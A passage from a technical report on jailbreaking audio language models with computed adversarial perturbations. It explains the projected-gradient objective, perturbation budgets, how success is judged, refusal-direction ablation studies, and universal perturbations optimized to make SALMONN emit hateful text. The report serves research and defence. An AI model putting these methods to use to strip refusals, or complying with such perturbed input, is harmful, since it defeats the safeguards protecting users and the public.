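# Gradient-Based Audio Perturbations and Jailbreaks of Audio Language Models

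## How audio language models hear, and how a perturbation is computed

An audio language model takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. These models power the voice modes of general assistants, summarize meetings, describe music and use software tools to carry out spoken commands. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse.

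This report covers jailbreaks that are computed, unlike those that rely on clever wording. An attacker with white-box access, meaning possession of the model's parameters, can compute a small change to a recording that steers the model towards a chosen answer. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the original recording is called the carrier. To a listener, the altered recording may sound unchanged or slightly noisy. The evidence that this works is stronger than the evidence for why it works. One explanation is that the perturbation pushes the model's internal state into a misaligned region, a set of states from which the model complies with requests it should refuse. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of how sound gets into a language model and exactly what an attacker computes.

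### From waveform to answer

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace air pressure over time. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, is a frequent target of these attacks. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model processes audio. Software first resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second, then computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound carries in each frequency band at each moment. The table has 128 bands, spaced on the mel scale, which roughly follows human pitch perception. Each column summarizes a 25-millisecond window, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech fills about 100 columns.

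The audio encoder is the network that turns this table into vectors. Qwen2-Audio's encoder began as a copy of the one in Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. After a pooling step, each vector covers about 40 milliseconds of sound. A projector, usually a small network, maps the vectors into the language model's input space, where the vectors for typed words also lie. From there on the language model handles 25 sound vectors a second much as it handles text, and predicts its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, write the path in one line, with x for the sound and ŷ for the answer:

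ŷ = argmax over y of P(y | Enc(x), prompt)

The answer is the most probable text given the encoder's output and whatever text prompt came with it.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe the encoder, projector and language model as the standard components. The language model has most of the parameters. *Voxtral* (2025), the report on two open models from the French company Mistral, gives the smaller one 640 million parameters in the encoder, 25 million in the projector and 3.6 billion in the language model proper. Models differ most in how much they compress the audio before it reaches the language model. Voxtral passes on 12.5 vectors a second. The model described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) uses the same kind of spectrogram as Qwen2-Audio but passes on only 6.25 vectors a second, each covering 160 milliseconds.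 Each vector still covers 2,560 samples of the waveform, and an attacker can adjust every sample.

In an older design, a speech recognizer writes a transcript, a separate text model answers it, and a synthesizer reads the answer aloud. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move away from this design to its delay and its loss of acoustic information. The transcript was useful for security, though, because any change an attacker made to the sound could reach the language model only as words, which a text filter could check first. An end-to-end model has no such checkpoint. Its sound vectors can carry tone, background noise and speaker identity, and they need not correspond to any sentence.

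End-to-end models pass sound to the language model as continuous features or discrete tokens. Continuous features, used in Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral, are vectors that can take any value. To produce discrete tokens, a quantizer replaces each stretch of sound with the closest entry in a fixed codebook, and the language model reads the entry numbers as extra vocabulary. Some systems contain both kinds of component; *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a continuous encoder alongside a discrete tokenizer. Tokens make gradient-based attacks harder because a tiny change to the sound either leaves a token unchanged or swaps it for another, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Chen and colleagues overcame this obstacle by estimating the gradient. Luo and colleagues argue that tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous features keep those cues but give adversaries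 more room to manipulate the input.

### Why refusals learned from text may miss speech

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) describes the typical audio language model as a speech front end attached to a text model that is already safety-aligned. The hope is that a spoken request will be close to its typed equivalent in representation space (the space of the model's activation vectors at a given layer) and so trigger the same refusal.

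*The Alignment Curse* (2026) argues that training teaches the encoder to place sound in regions that the text model already handles well, so the same words should produce similar activations whether spoken or typed, especially in the middle and later layers. The text model's weaknesses then carry over to audio. The match between speech and text can be loose, however. *MMAligner* (2026), which studies language models with several kinds of input, locates a boundary beyond which a model refuses typed requests. Unsafe text mostly fell on the refusing side, while unsafe multimodal inputs tended to shift to the other side, although the boundary still predicted refusals.

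Developers differ in how much they use audio in safety training. Mistral tuned Voxtral with a reward model that scored its answers but received a transcript instead of the audio, so it could not penalize a bad response to anything in the audio besides the words. Chu and colleagues included audio in preference tuning, using responses that people had labelled good or bad. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can undo safety training, even when the new data are harmless.

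Some models give more unsafe answers when a harmful request is spoken rather than written, even with no perturbation. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the same 520 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The share of unsafe answers from SALMONN 13B, an early open model, rose from 48% with text to 73% with a neutral voice, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 1.0% to 0.2%. Across the ten models, neutral speech made five less safe and five safer. Feng and colleagues conclude that speech is the weaker channel. Averaging over six emotional tones supports this only narrowly, with speech less safe than text for six models and safer for four.

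Other measurements are just as mixed. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to audio, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), every open model refused more than 91% of plain harmful requests, but safeguards that worked in text only partly carried over to speech. *SpeechJBB* (2026) reports a worse baseline, with models complying with harmful requests in plain single-language speech 16% of the time on average and Voxtral complying 47% of the time.

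The gap in refusal rates between text and speech depends on the model, and several current models refuse spoken requests about as reliably as typed ones. However, a high refusal rate on ordinary speech is only weak evidence that a model will resist a computed perturbation, because the attacker searches for audio that people and synthesizers would not normally produce.

### The optimization problem

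Let x be the carrier, δ the perturbation, F the model and y an output that the attacker has chosen. The attacker solves

minimize L(F(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

The loss L measures how far the model is from producing y. In practice it is the cross-entropy, the sum of the negative log-probabilities the model assigns to the successive tokens of y, so a lower loss means y is more likely. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any sample, expressed as a fraction of full scale (the largest value the recording format can hold).

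For a jailbreak, y is often just the opening of an answer that agrees to the request. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Amazon, chose such openings because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. But this does not always happen. Foo and Lee shifted models' first token from refusal towards compliance by editing activations along a refusal direction (a direction whose removal makes a model less inclined to refuse). After this edit, 75% of refusals became harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, but none did in DeSTA2.5, another open model.

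The usual method for the problem is projected gradient descent. The attacker runs the model on the recording and computes the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally trains a network, then carries the loss backwards through language model, projector, encoder and spectrogram to the waveform, and yields for every sample the direction in which a nudge would lower the loss. The model's parameters stay fixed; only the sound changes. Each sample moves a small step in its own direction. Any sample that has strayed beyond ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and this clipping is the "projection". Then the cycle repeats. In symbols, with step size α and Π for the clipping:

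x ← Π[ x − α · sign(∇ₓL) ]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method the standard test of robustness. They worked on image classifiers, where the attacker raises the loss on the correct label instead of lowering it on a chosen one. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around a single image and found many different perturbations with nearly the same final loss. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not find a perturbation with a much higher loss. The finding comes from small image networks and may not hold for a model with billions of parameters, but it explains why researchers treat a failed run of this method as some evidence of robustness.

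The method is harder to apply to text because tokens are discrete. A gradient may indicate that a token's vector should shift slightly in some direction, but no token has the shifted vector, so the attacker has to try substitutions one by one. For this reason, Peri and colleagues describe the text methods as computationally demanding searches or approximations. Audio samples are also discrete, but the steps between values are so small that this hardly matters. In a 16-bit recording, an ε of 0.001 lets each sample move about 33 steps in either direction. A spoken request also has far more samples than its text has words. The requests that Feng and colleagues used average 12 words as text and 7.3 seconds as speech, or about 117,000 samples.

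### A toy example

The sheer number of samples does most of the work, and a model simple enough for mental arithmetic shows how. Suppose a model's inclination to comply is a single score, a weighted sum of the samples in one second of sound:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀₀x₁₆₀₀₀

Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.001. To raise the score as far as ε allows, the attacker adds 0.001 to each sample with a positive weight and subtracts 0.001 from each sample with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, so changing all 16,000 samples raises it by 0.8.

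If the signs are chosen at random instead, each contribution is as large as before, but about half have the wrong sign and most of the total cancels. The typical shift is 0.00005 × √16,000, or about 0.006. This is about 126 times smaller than the shift with aligned signs, even though the two perturbations have the same peak and the same energy. The gap widens with length because the aligned sum grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the random sum grows only with its square root. Over four seconds, the aligned shift is 3.2 and the typical random shift is 0.013.

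Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They wrote the aligned shift as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. They proposed that real networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and supported this with an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. One of their image classifiers got 89% of the altered digits wrong.

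The linear approximation breaks down sooner for speech. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that a single gradient step could garble a speech recognizer's transcript but could not produce a phrase of their choice. The loss fell quickly at first along the gradient, then levelled off well short of the target, while a search that recomputed the gradient at each step reached it. They attributed this to the conversion into frequency features and to the network's many recurrent layers. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in images, where larger perturbations bore less resemblance to the gradient at the starting point. The toy example therefore explains why many tiny coordinated changes add up and why random noise of equal loudness does so little, but it does not predict how large an ε a given model withstands, and the figure of 126 is not a forecast for any real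 system.

### How loud is a perturbation?

Engineers give the level of a digital signal in decibels relative to full scale (dBFS), which is 20 · log₁₀ of the amplitude. Full scale is 0 and everything quieter is negative. A budget ε caps the peak of the perturbation at 20 · log₁₀(ε). The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares energies over the whole recording instead:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ² )

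Higher values mean a quieter perturbation. Peri and colleagues call the same formula the signal-to-perturbation ratio. The last column below assumes a carrier with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, a plausible level for recorded speech, and a perturbation that is as large as its budget allows at every sample.

| ε | Peak level | Steps in a 16-bit recording | SNR on this carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
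| 0.001 | −60 dBFS | 33 | 40 dB |
| 0.01 | −40 dBFS | 328 | 20 dB |
| 0.2 | −14 dBFS | 6,554 | −6 dB |

At an ε of 0.2, the perturbation may carry more energy than the speech, so it is hard to describe as a small change. Readers need to know ε to judge a claim that an attack is inaudible.

Papers also measure decibels from different reference points. Carlini and Wagner subtract the peak level of the carrier from the peak level of the perturbation, so their −31 dB is relative to the carrier rather than to full scale (dBFS). On a carrier that peaks at half of full scale, it corresponds to an ε of about 0.014. None of these figures measures what a person hears, because the same hiss can be inaudible under a loud vowel and noticeable in the pause after it.

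### Who decides that an attack succeeded

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that a given judge counts as successful, so findings can change with the judge. The simplest judge is a program that searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Feng and colleagues used both this method and a GPT-4o judge. For SALMONN 7B with a neutral voice, 83% of answers contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 34% unsafe. Nine of the ten models did worse with a neutral voice than with text when judged by phrase matching, compared with five when judged by GPT-4o.

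Jailbreaks of these models are hard to judge partly because the models mishear. In one example from Peri and colleagues, a question about laundering money drew a harmless explanation of lending it. A phrase matcher would count that answer as a jailbreak. Peri and colleagues required an answer to be both unsafe and relevant to the question, and used Claude 2.1, a language model from Anthropic, as the judge. They labelled 100 answers by hand and chose the instructions that brought the judge's labels closest to their own. They acknowledge that it will sometimes differ from a human reader. *SpeechJBB* handles answers that are neither refusals nor successes differently, reporting them separately as deflections.

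An attack's success rate also depends on which requests are counted and how many tries the attack gets. A rate over all requests includes those the model would have answered without the perturbation. Peri and colleagues isolated the perturbation's effect by counting only recordings that had drawn a safe answer beforehand. But they stopped each search at the first answer the judge counted as a success, so each attack had many chances and needed only one success.

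### Two early attacks

Researchers computed perturbations against speech recognition systems before audio language models existed. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open version of DeepSpeech with full access to its parameters. For each of 100 volunteer recordings from the Common Voice collection, they picked ten wrong transcripts at random and counted a success only if DeepSpeech's output matched the chosen phrase exactly. Every attempt succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB relative to the carrier, which they liken to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The method could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, at −20 dB, and transcribe speech as nothing, with distortion below −45 dB. Each example took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card. However, a little random noise could undo the standard examples,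 and they stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. The task was also easier than a jailbreak in one respect, because DeepSpeech had not been trained to refuse anything.

Peri and colleagues applied the method to models trained to refuse harmful questions. They built four speech language models on two open text models, Flan-T5 and Mistral, and had 15 speakers read 180 harmful questions, for a total of 360 recordings. White-box perturbations succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had first answered safely. The perturbations were so quiet, with an SNR of 62 to 68 dB, that the team did not enforce a limit on their size. Random noise succeeded less than 8% of the time on the same models. Noise had only three tries per recording, which makes the attacks look better by comparison, but noise at 30 dB was roughly 40 to 80 times stronger in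 amplitude than the attacks and still succeeded far less often. A larger limitation is that neither text model originally had explicit safety training. The Amazon team added it, so the experiment shows how that training fails but not how a more thoroughly trained model would do. Transfer, meaning success on a model other than the one used to compute the perturbation, was poor. Between the team's own models, it ranged from 0% to about 20%. On SpeechGPT, a public model from another group, the perturbations worked on 6% and 10% of recordings, depending on the source model, while random noise worked on more than 20%.

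## Where a model's refusal of spoken requests is represented

Peri and colleagues recorded what their models answered under attack, which shows that refusals failed but not what went wrong inside the models. One explanation is that the attacks move a model's internal state into a misaligned region. A shift in that state is not enough to support this explanation, because the model computes its answer from the state and every successful attack therefore shifts it. Testing the explanation requires a way to tell whether a state lies in the region and a prediction of what happens when it moves back out.

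### Early plots of internal states

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, gave four open audio language models 350 harmful questions and a harmless counterpart to each, as text and as synthetic speech. They took the last layer's activation vector at the final position of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, and plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close.

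In Qwen-Audio, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups as text but mixed together as speech. In its successor, Qwen2-Audio, the two groups were clearly separated as text and separated by a much narrower margin as speech. In the two SALMONN models, they mixed in both text and speech. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a text model that had never had safety training. The models' behaviour roughly matched these patterns. With nearly the same wording, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer rose from 19% for text to 57% for speech in Qwen-Audio, and from 11% to 28% in Qwen2-Audio.

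Yang and colleagues also paired typed questions with recordings of silence or random noise. These recordings carried no information, but they moved the models' internal states and changed how often the models answered harmful questions. The team conjectured that an attacker with the model's parameters could search for a perturbation that moves a query to "a position of safety misalignment", but they did not compute one. One of their results also shows that distance from the normal position is a poor measure of danger. Longer silences moved SALMONN-7B's states steadily further from where they began, while harmful answers became only slightly more common.

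Such plots depend heavily on how they are made. When Yang and colleagues averaged the vectors over the whole prompt instead of taking the final position, typed harmful and harmless questions fell into one mixed cluster. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) plotted Qwen2-Audio's vectors for questions from the same source and found nearly the opposite pattern. Spoken harmful and harmless questions were separate at every layer, while typed ones overlapped in the early layers and separated only in later ones. The two teams used different speech synthesizers and wrote their harmless questions differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

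### A direction that researchers can remove

Foo and Lee intervened on the internal states instead of plotting them. They assembled 588 pairs of spoken prompts in 14 categories of harm, all read by one synthetic voice. Each pair matched a harmful prompt from one of three public test sets with a harmless prompt built from a template on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how response teams contain it.

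At a given layer, they took the activation vector at the last position of each prompt and averaged these vectors over the harmful prompts (μ_H) and the harmless ones (μ_B). The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

r = (μ_H − μ_B) / ‖μ_H − μ_B‖

The coordinate of a state x along this direction is the dot product x·r. Ablation removes that coordinate and leaves the rest of the state alone, apart from a factor ρ that restores the vector's original length:

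x′ = ρ [ x − (x·r) r ]

To measure the effect, Foo and Lee compared two short lists of tokens, fixed in advance. R holds tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and C holds tokens that typically open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". With z_t for the score (logit) that the model gives token t as the first token of its answer, the refusal margin is

G(x) = log Σ_{t in R} exp(z_t) − log Σ_{t in C} exp(z_t)

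G is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the refusal openers' total probability to the compliance openers' total probability. If the refusal openers have a combined probability of 0.90 and the compliance openers 0.05, the ratio is 18 and G is about 2.9. A negative G means that the model is more likely to start with a compliance opener than a refusal opener.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers. Foo and Lee fitted the direction on ten categories of harm and tested it on the other four, which held 238 pairs. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin by 7.10, from 6.85 to −0.25. Refusal openers went from about 940 times as likely as compliance openers to slightly less likely. The reduction was 0.10 at layer 8 and 2.51 at layer 14, peaked at 9.19 at layer 17, and was still 5.43 at layer 20. Removing random directions changed the margin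 by at most 0.02 at any of the main test sites.

At the projector, where sound enters the language model, removing the corresponding direction changed the margin by only −0.013, and removing 16 dimensions at once changed it by −0.14. Replacing the encoder's output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7 in a small test on 16 clips, so the sound still mattered. The experiment found no compact refusal signal at the projector, but it could have missed a signal spread across time, because Foo and Lee fitted the direction to averages over each clip. They used averages because the projector has no single position that sums up the prompt. A perturbation has to pass through the projector, and it may form a pattern there that averaging blurs.

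A second intervention tested whether the coordinate was responsible for the effect. Foo and Lee recorded each prompt's coordinate at layer 16, ablated the direction, and then added the recorded value back. This restored 95% of the lost margin on average, while restoring a random coordinate recovered none of it. Adding the direction to harmless prompts raised their margin by 7.24.

With these operations, "misaligned region" can be defined in a testable way. For a given model and layer, it is the set of states whose coordinate along the refusal direction is so low that the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. If a perturbation works by moving the model's state into this region, the coordinate should be lower than for the same request in clean audio. Restoring the clean value should then bring the refusal back, and equally large changes in random directions should not. Foo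 and Lee did not run this test on perturbed audio, as they used only unaltered synthetic speech.

### How much of the effect concerns harm

The −7.10 probably overstates how much refusal depends on harmful content. The harmful prompts were natural commands and the harmless ones followed templates, so the direction may partly separate two styles of sentence. When Foo and Lee refitted it with naturally worded harmless questions from XSTest, a public test for needless refusals, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, smaller in magnitude than the 3.55 they required to count a layer as part of the causal band. The refitted direction still had a far larger effect at layer 16 than at layer 8, where it changed the margin by −0.03.

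Another control, in which Foo and Lee fitted directions between two sets of harmless prompts, weakens the case a little more. These directions should have had nothing to do with refusal, but across eight such splits the margin moved by 0.47 on average and 1.89 at most, slightly more than with the XSTest refit. Ablation also lowered the margin on harmless XSTest questions by about 2.9 in two other synthetic voices, compared with about 7 for the harmful questions. Foo and Lee therefore call the direction "refusal-linked" and do not claim that it represents harmfulness alone.

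The margin also covers only the first token. To check whether the full answers changed, Foo and Lee had each model generate up to 512 tokens and ran an automatic classifier on the output. The table gives their figures for all five models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused before ablation | Margin before | Layer ablated | Change in margin | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
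| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | 16 of 28 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | 18 of 30 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | 20 of 28 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | 20 of 32 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | 20 of 32 | −6.03 | 0% |

The figures for Audio Flamingo 3 are less reliable because Foo and Lee fitted and tested its direction on the same 41 refused prompts. In every model, ablation inside the language model had a much larger effect than ablation at the audio interface. The effect on written answers varied far more than the effect on the margin.

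Part of the explanation may be that the margins of Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 stay above zero. Adding the change to the starting margin leaves them at about 5.4 and 2.2, so both models would still lean towards refusing. Foo and Lee warn that the two columns come from separate runs, so these sums are only rough estimates. The sums also don't explain why fewer refusals became harmful answers in Voxtral than in Qwen2.5-Omni, since Voxtral's margin would end up lower, at −1.5. A measured fall in the margin needs to be checked against the written answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of G agreed with judges of the full text in 97% of cases where the margin was further than 3 from zero, but in only 70% of answers written after ablation, whose margins were close to zero.

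### Why a readable property may go unused

Researchers often look for a property inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that later layers use it. For example, suppose a state has two coordinates, a and b, both equal to 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the later layers compute the margin as 8a − 2. A probe that reads only b classifies every request correctly, but setting b to zero leaves the margin for a harmful request at 6. Setting a to zero lowers it to −2.

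Foo and Lee measured how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-Omni using AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. The score was at least 0.997 at every language-model layer they tested, including layer 8, where ablating the direction had about one-seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16.

Removing one component at a time can also make components that the model uses look unused. If the later layers in the toy model used whichever coordinate was larger, removing either one alone would change nothing. Foo and Lee checked for this by ablating layers 8 to 15 together, which changed the margin by −6.01. Later layers may therefore compensate when the direction is removed from only one early layer. But the group includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself, so the result does not show whether they do.

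In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected harmful recordings that had drawn unsafe answers from six models, and trained probes to distinguish them from harmless recordings. The probes did increasingly well in the middle and late layers, but the probability of tokens that begin a refusal stayed near zero throughout. They call this a "risk-to-refusal gap" and conclude that the models retain the risk information but fail to act on it.

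That conclusion fits the view that a jailbreak disables refusal but leaves recognition intact, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The team kept only harmful recordings that had already produced unsafe answers, so the refusal probability in the last layers was almost certain to be low. The probes may also have detected the form of the jailbreaks, which included altered waveforms and staged conversations, rather than any risk the model recognized. Showing that the model could have used the information the probes detected would require an intervention like Foo and Lee's.

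### How closely speech follows text

If an audio language model inherits its refusals from a text model, a refusal direction fitted on typed prompts should also affect its refusals of spoken prompts. This largely holds in Qwen2.5-Omni. Foo and Lee fitted a direction on typed versions of the spoken prompts and ablated it while the model processed speech. This had 0.99 times the effect of ablating a direction fitted on speech. Transfer from speech to text was weaker, at 0.73, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical. Shared wording does not fully explain the transfer, because the effect on 47 spoken paraphrases that shared few words with the originals was still 0.75 times as large as on the originals.

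Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, found an even closer match in the same model, with text and audio directions that had a cosine similarity of 0.974 and almost the same length. The match did not hold when a request was split between typed text and another kind of input. The refusal signal then rose until layer 12, dropped sharply and recovered to only about 0.7 of the level typical of harmful text. Refusals fell from over 90% to about 75%. Most of the loss came from a shorter refusal vector and little from a change in its direction, so a model can become more compliant because its refusal signal weakens.

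Lin and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio by adding directions derived from speech, but both models became less safe. One of these directions ran from harmful prompts to harmless ones, the reverse of Foo and Lee's. Adding it should weaken refusal if Foo and Lee are right, so this failure is consistent with their result. But Lin and colleagues also tried a direction from complied-with requests to refused ones, and it failed too, which a reversed sign cannot explain. Foo and Lee did not test either model, and their result may not extend to every audio language model.

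*The Alignment Curse* offers a mathematical bound on how far behaviour can differ between speech and text. Let δ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the internal states that speech and text produce. This divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Then

| P_audio(unsafe) − P_text(unsafe) | ≤ √(δ/2)

When the divergence δ is 0.02, the chance of an unsafe answer can differ by at most 0.10 between text and speech. When δ is 2 or more, the bound is 1, which allows any difference. For jailbreaks that rely on persuasive wording, the paper's estimate of δ in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni was 0.02, and the average harmfulness score was 0.84 for text and 0.75 for the same prompts read aloud. For jailbreaks that depend on code-like formatting, which speech synthesis garbles, the estimate was 3.33 and the score fell from 0.62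 to 0.36. In another model, InteractiveOmni, all the estimates exceeded 3, and the score for persuasive prompts fell from 0.83 to 0.35.

These results fit the theorem, but the estimates do not guarantee that its condition holds. The researchers compressed each state to 15 dimensions before estimating the divergence. Compression can hide differences between speech and text but cannot add any, so the true divergence may be larger than estimated. The paper also excludes perturbations that deliberately break the match between speech and text, so its bound does not cover them. Where the match holds, both safe and unsafe behaviour carry over from text to speech.

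Similar internal states do not always lead to similar answers. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave Qwen2.5-Omni the same reasoning questions as text and as speech. The internal states closely matched in the middle layers, yet the model answered 73% correctly from text and 60% from speech. On questions it got right in only one form, the correct answer had a larger lead in the last six layers when the question came in that form. MiniCPM-o showed a similar pattern, while in Qwen2-Audio the states matched poorly. The questions were unrelated to safety, but the result is a reason not to infer from similar middle-layer states that a model refuses spoken and written requests equally.

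Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, tested by intervention whether the difference between text and other inputs weakens refusal. They measured the average displacement, or drift, between typed requests and equivalent requests that used sound or images. They then removed the part of it that lay along the refusal direction. Call the remaining drift g. In three models, the further a state lay along g, the more refused and answered requests overlapped along the refusal direction, and the more often attacks succeeded. Subtracting a multiple of g from the state generally reduced unsafe answers:

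h′ = h − λg

Because g is perpendicular to the refusal direction, this edit does not change the refusal coordinate at the layer where it is made. The coordinate rises only as later layers process the corrected state. This is better evidence for a misaligned region than any plot, and it suggests that one coordinate may not fully describe the region. A state can be unsafe because it lies far from the area where safety training on text shaped the model's responses. However, large corrections also damaged general ability. Images drifted further than sound, so the average may describe audio poorly. Guo and colleagues distinguish this broad weakness from attacks computed for individual inputs.

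The size of the weakness depends on the test. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the smallest model Guo and colleagues used, gave unsafe answers to 57% of the audio requests in one benchmark. *The Alignment Curse* reports an average harmfulness score of only 0.06 for the same model on plain spoken requests from another benchmark.

### Refusals lost with the sound unchanged

Unlike audio perturbations, which change only the sound, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* shows how much refusal can depend on the language model alone. The researchers kept the audio encoders fixed and trained only the language models on harmless spoken questions. When they used the quarter of one dataset closest in meaning to harmful requests, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers on a standard test rose from 4.6% to 87%. A random quarter of the same data raised it to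 only 5.4%.

In two other models, the researchers measured the average coordinate along a refusal direction before and after fine-tuning. In Audio Flamingo 3, it fell from about 186 to about 8 at layer 26 in the worst case, when 32% of requests drew harmful answers. They conclude that the models still detect harmful content but have stopped refusing it. The encoders stayed the same and general reasoning changed little, but neither fact shows that the fine-tuned language model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. More persuasive evidence comes from a further experiment, in which a written instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced harmful answers on that test to below 1% in all three models. A model that could no longer tell the two kinds of request apart could have achieved this only by refusing indiscriminately.

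The coordinate tracked behaviour poorly in Qwen2.5-Omni. Fine-tuning on speech cut it from about 310 to about 37, yet only 9% of requests drew harmful answers. Fine-tuning on transcripts of the same data left it slightly higher, at about 42, but 16% of requests drew harmful answers. The direction itself may be unreliable, because the researchers computed it by comparing requests the original model had refused with those it had answered, and Qwen2.5-Omni had refused 519 and answered only one. Audio Flamingo 3 had answered 40, which makes its direction more reliable.

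### Three explanations of a successful perturbation

At least three explanations fit what researchers know about refusal in these models. They can overlap, since hidden words or a forced opening could also lower the refusal coordinate. A low coordinate under attack is therefore not enough to tell them apart, and each explanation needs its own test.

**Crossing a refusal boundary.** A testable version of Yang and colleagues' conjecture is that the perturbation moves the model's internal state into a region where refusal no longer operates, whatever the sound might mean to the model. If so, restoring the clean refusal coordinate, or undoing the drift that Guo and colleagues describe, should bring back refusals in the written answers. Activation-patching defences rely on a similar idea. One perturbation should also work on many unrelated requests, because the region doesn't depend on the particular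 request.

The perturbation may instead act as hidden speech, meaning words or a manner of speaking that people cannot make out but the model can process. Carlini and Wagner made a speech recognizer transcribe music as a chosen phrase, which shows that sound can carry such content. An audio language model might then respond much as it would to a typed jailbreak, because it represents speech and text similarly. If so, the model should report words or speech absent from the original recording when asked what it hears, and typing those words alongside the clean recording should produce similar answers. If the typed words have no such effect but the perturbation does, either the hidden content lies in something other than the words or this explanation is wrong.

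**Forcing the opening.** The perturbation may only produce the compliant opening that many attacks optimize for, after which the model continues from it. The refusal margin would then fall because it compares the probabilities of such opening words, and the internal shift would be a by-product. Researchers can test this by placing the same opening at the start of the model's answer to the clean recording. If harmful answers become about as common as under the perturbation, the opening is enough to explain the attack. If they remain rare, the perturbation must also affect what the model writes after the opening. Foo and Lee's results for Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 cannot settle this, because ablation may never have made a compliant opening more likely than a refusing one in those models.

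## SALMONN: what a universal perturbation says to the model

One way to test the boundary-crossing explanation is to check whether a single perturbation works on many unrelated requests. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) computed universal perturbations for SALMONN-7B, each meant to work on any request. They also ran a speech recognizer on the perturbed recordings, which gives some evidence on whether the perturbations act as hidden speech.

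### Training without a request

*SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance with two audio encoders. Whisper's encoder handles speech, and BEATs handles sounds such as music and gunshots. A projector turns their combined output into one vector for roughly every third of a second and passes the vectors to Vicuna, an open text model. Tang and colleagues trained only the projector and a small add-on to Vicuna. The training tasks they list, such as transcription and music captioning, don't include refusal, so SALMONN's refusals presumably come from Vicuna.

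Peri and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each spoken request. Gupta and colleagues typed the harmful request instead, and gave the model a perturbed recording that had nothing to do with it. They used five carriers from SALMONN's sample files: a song, a boy asking which mountain is the highest, and three clips of men talking over background noise. They also tried starting from silence and from random noise. Adapting a method that other researchers had used on image models, they minimized

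L(δ) = − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x + δ), for i = 1 to 66

Here t₁ to t₆₆ are hateful sentences about individuals and demographic groups. The text prompt was empty, so the search never involved a request.

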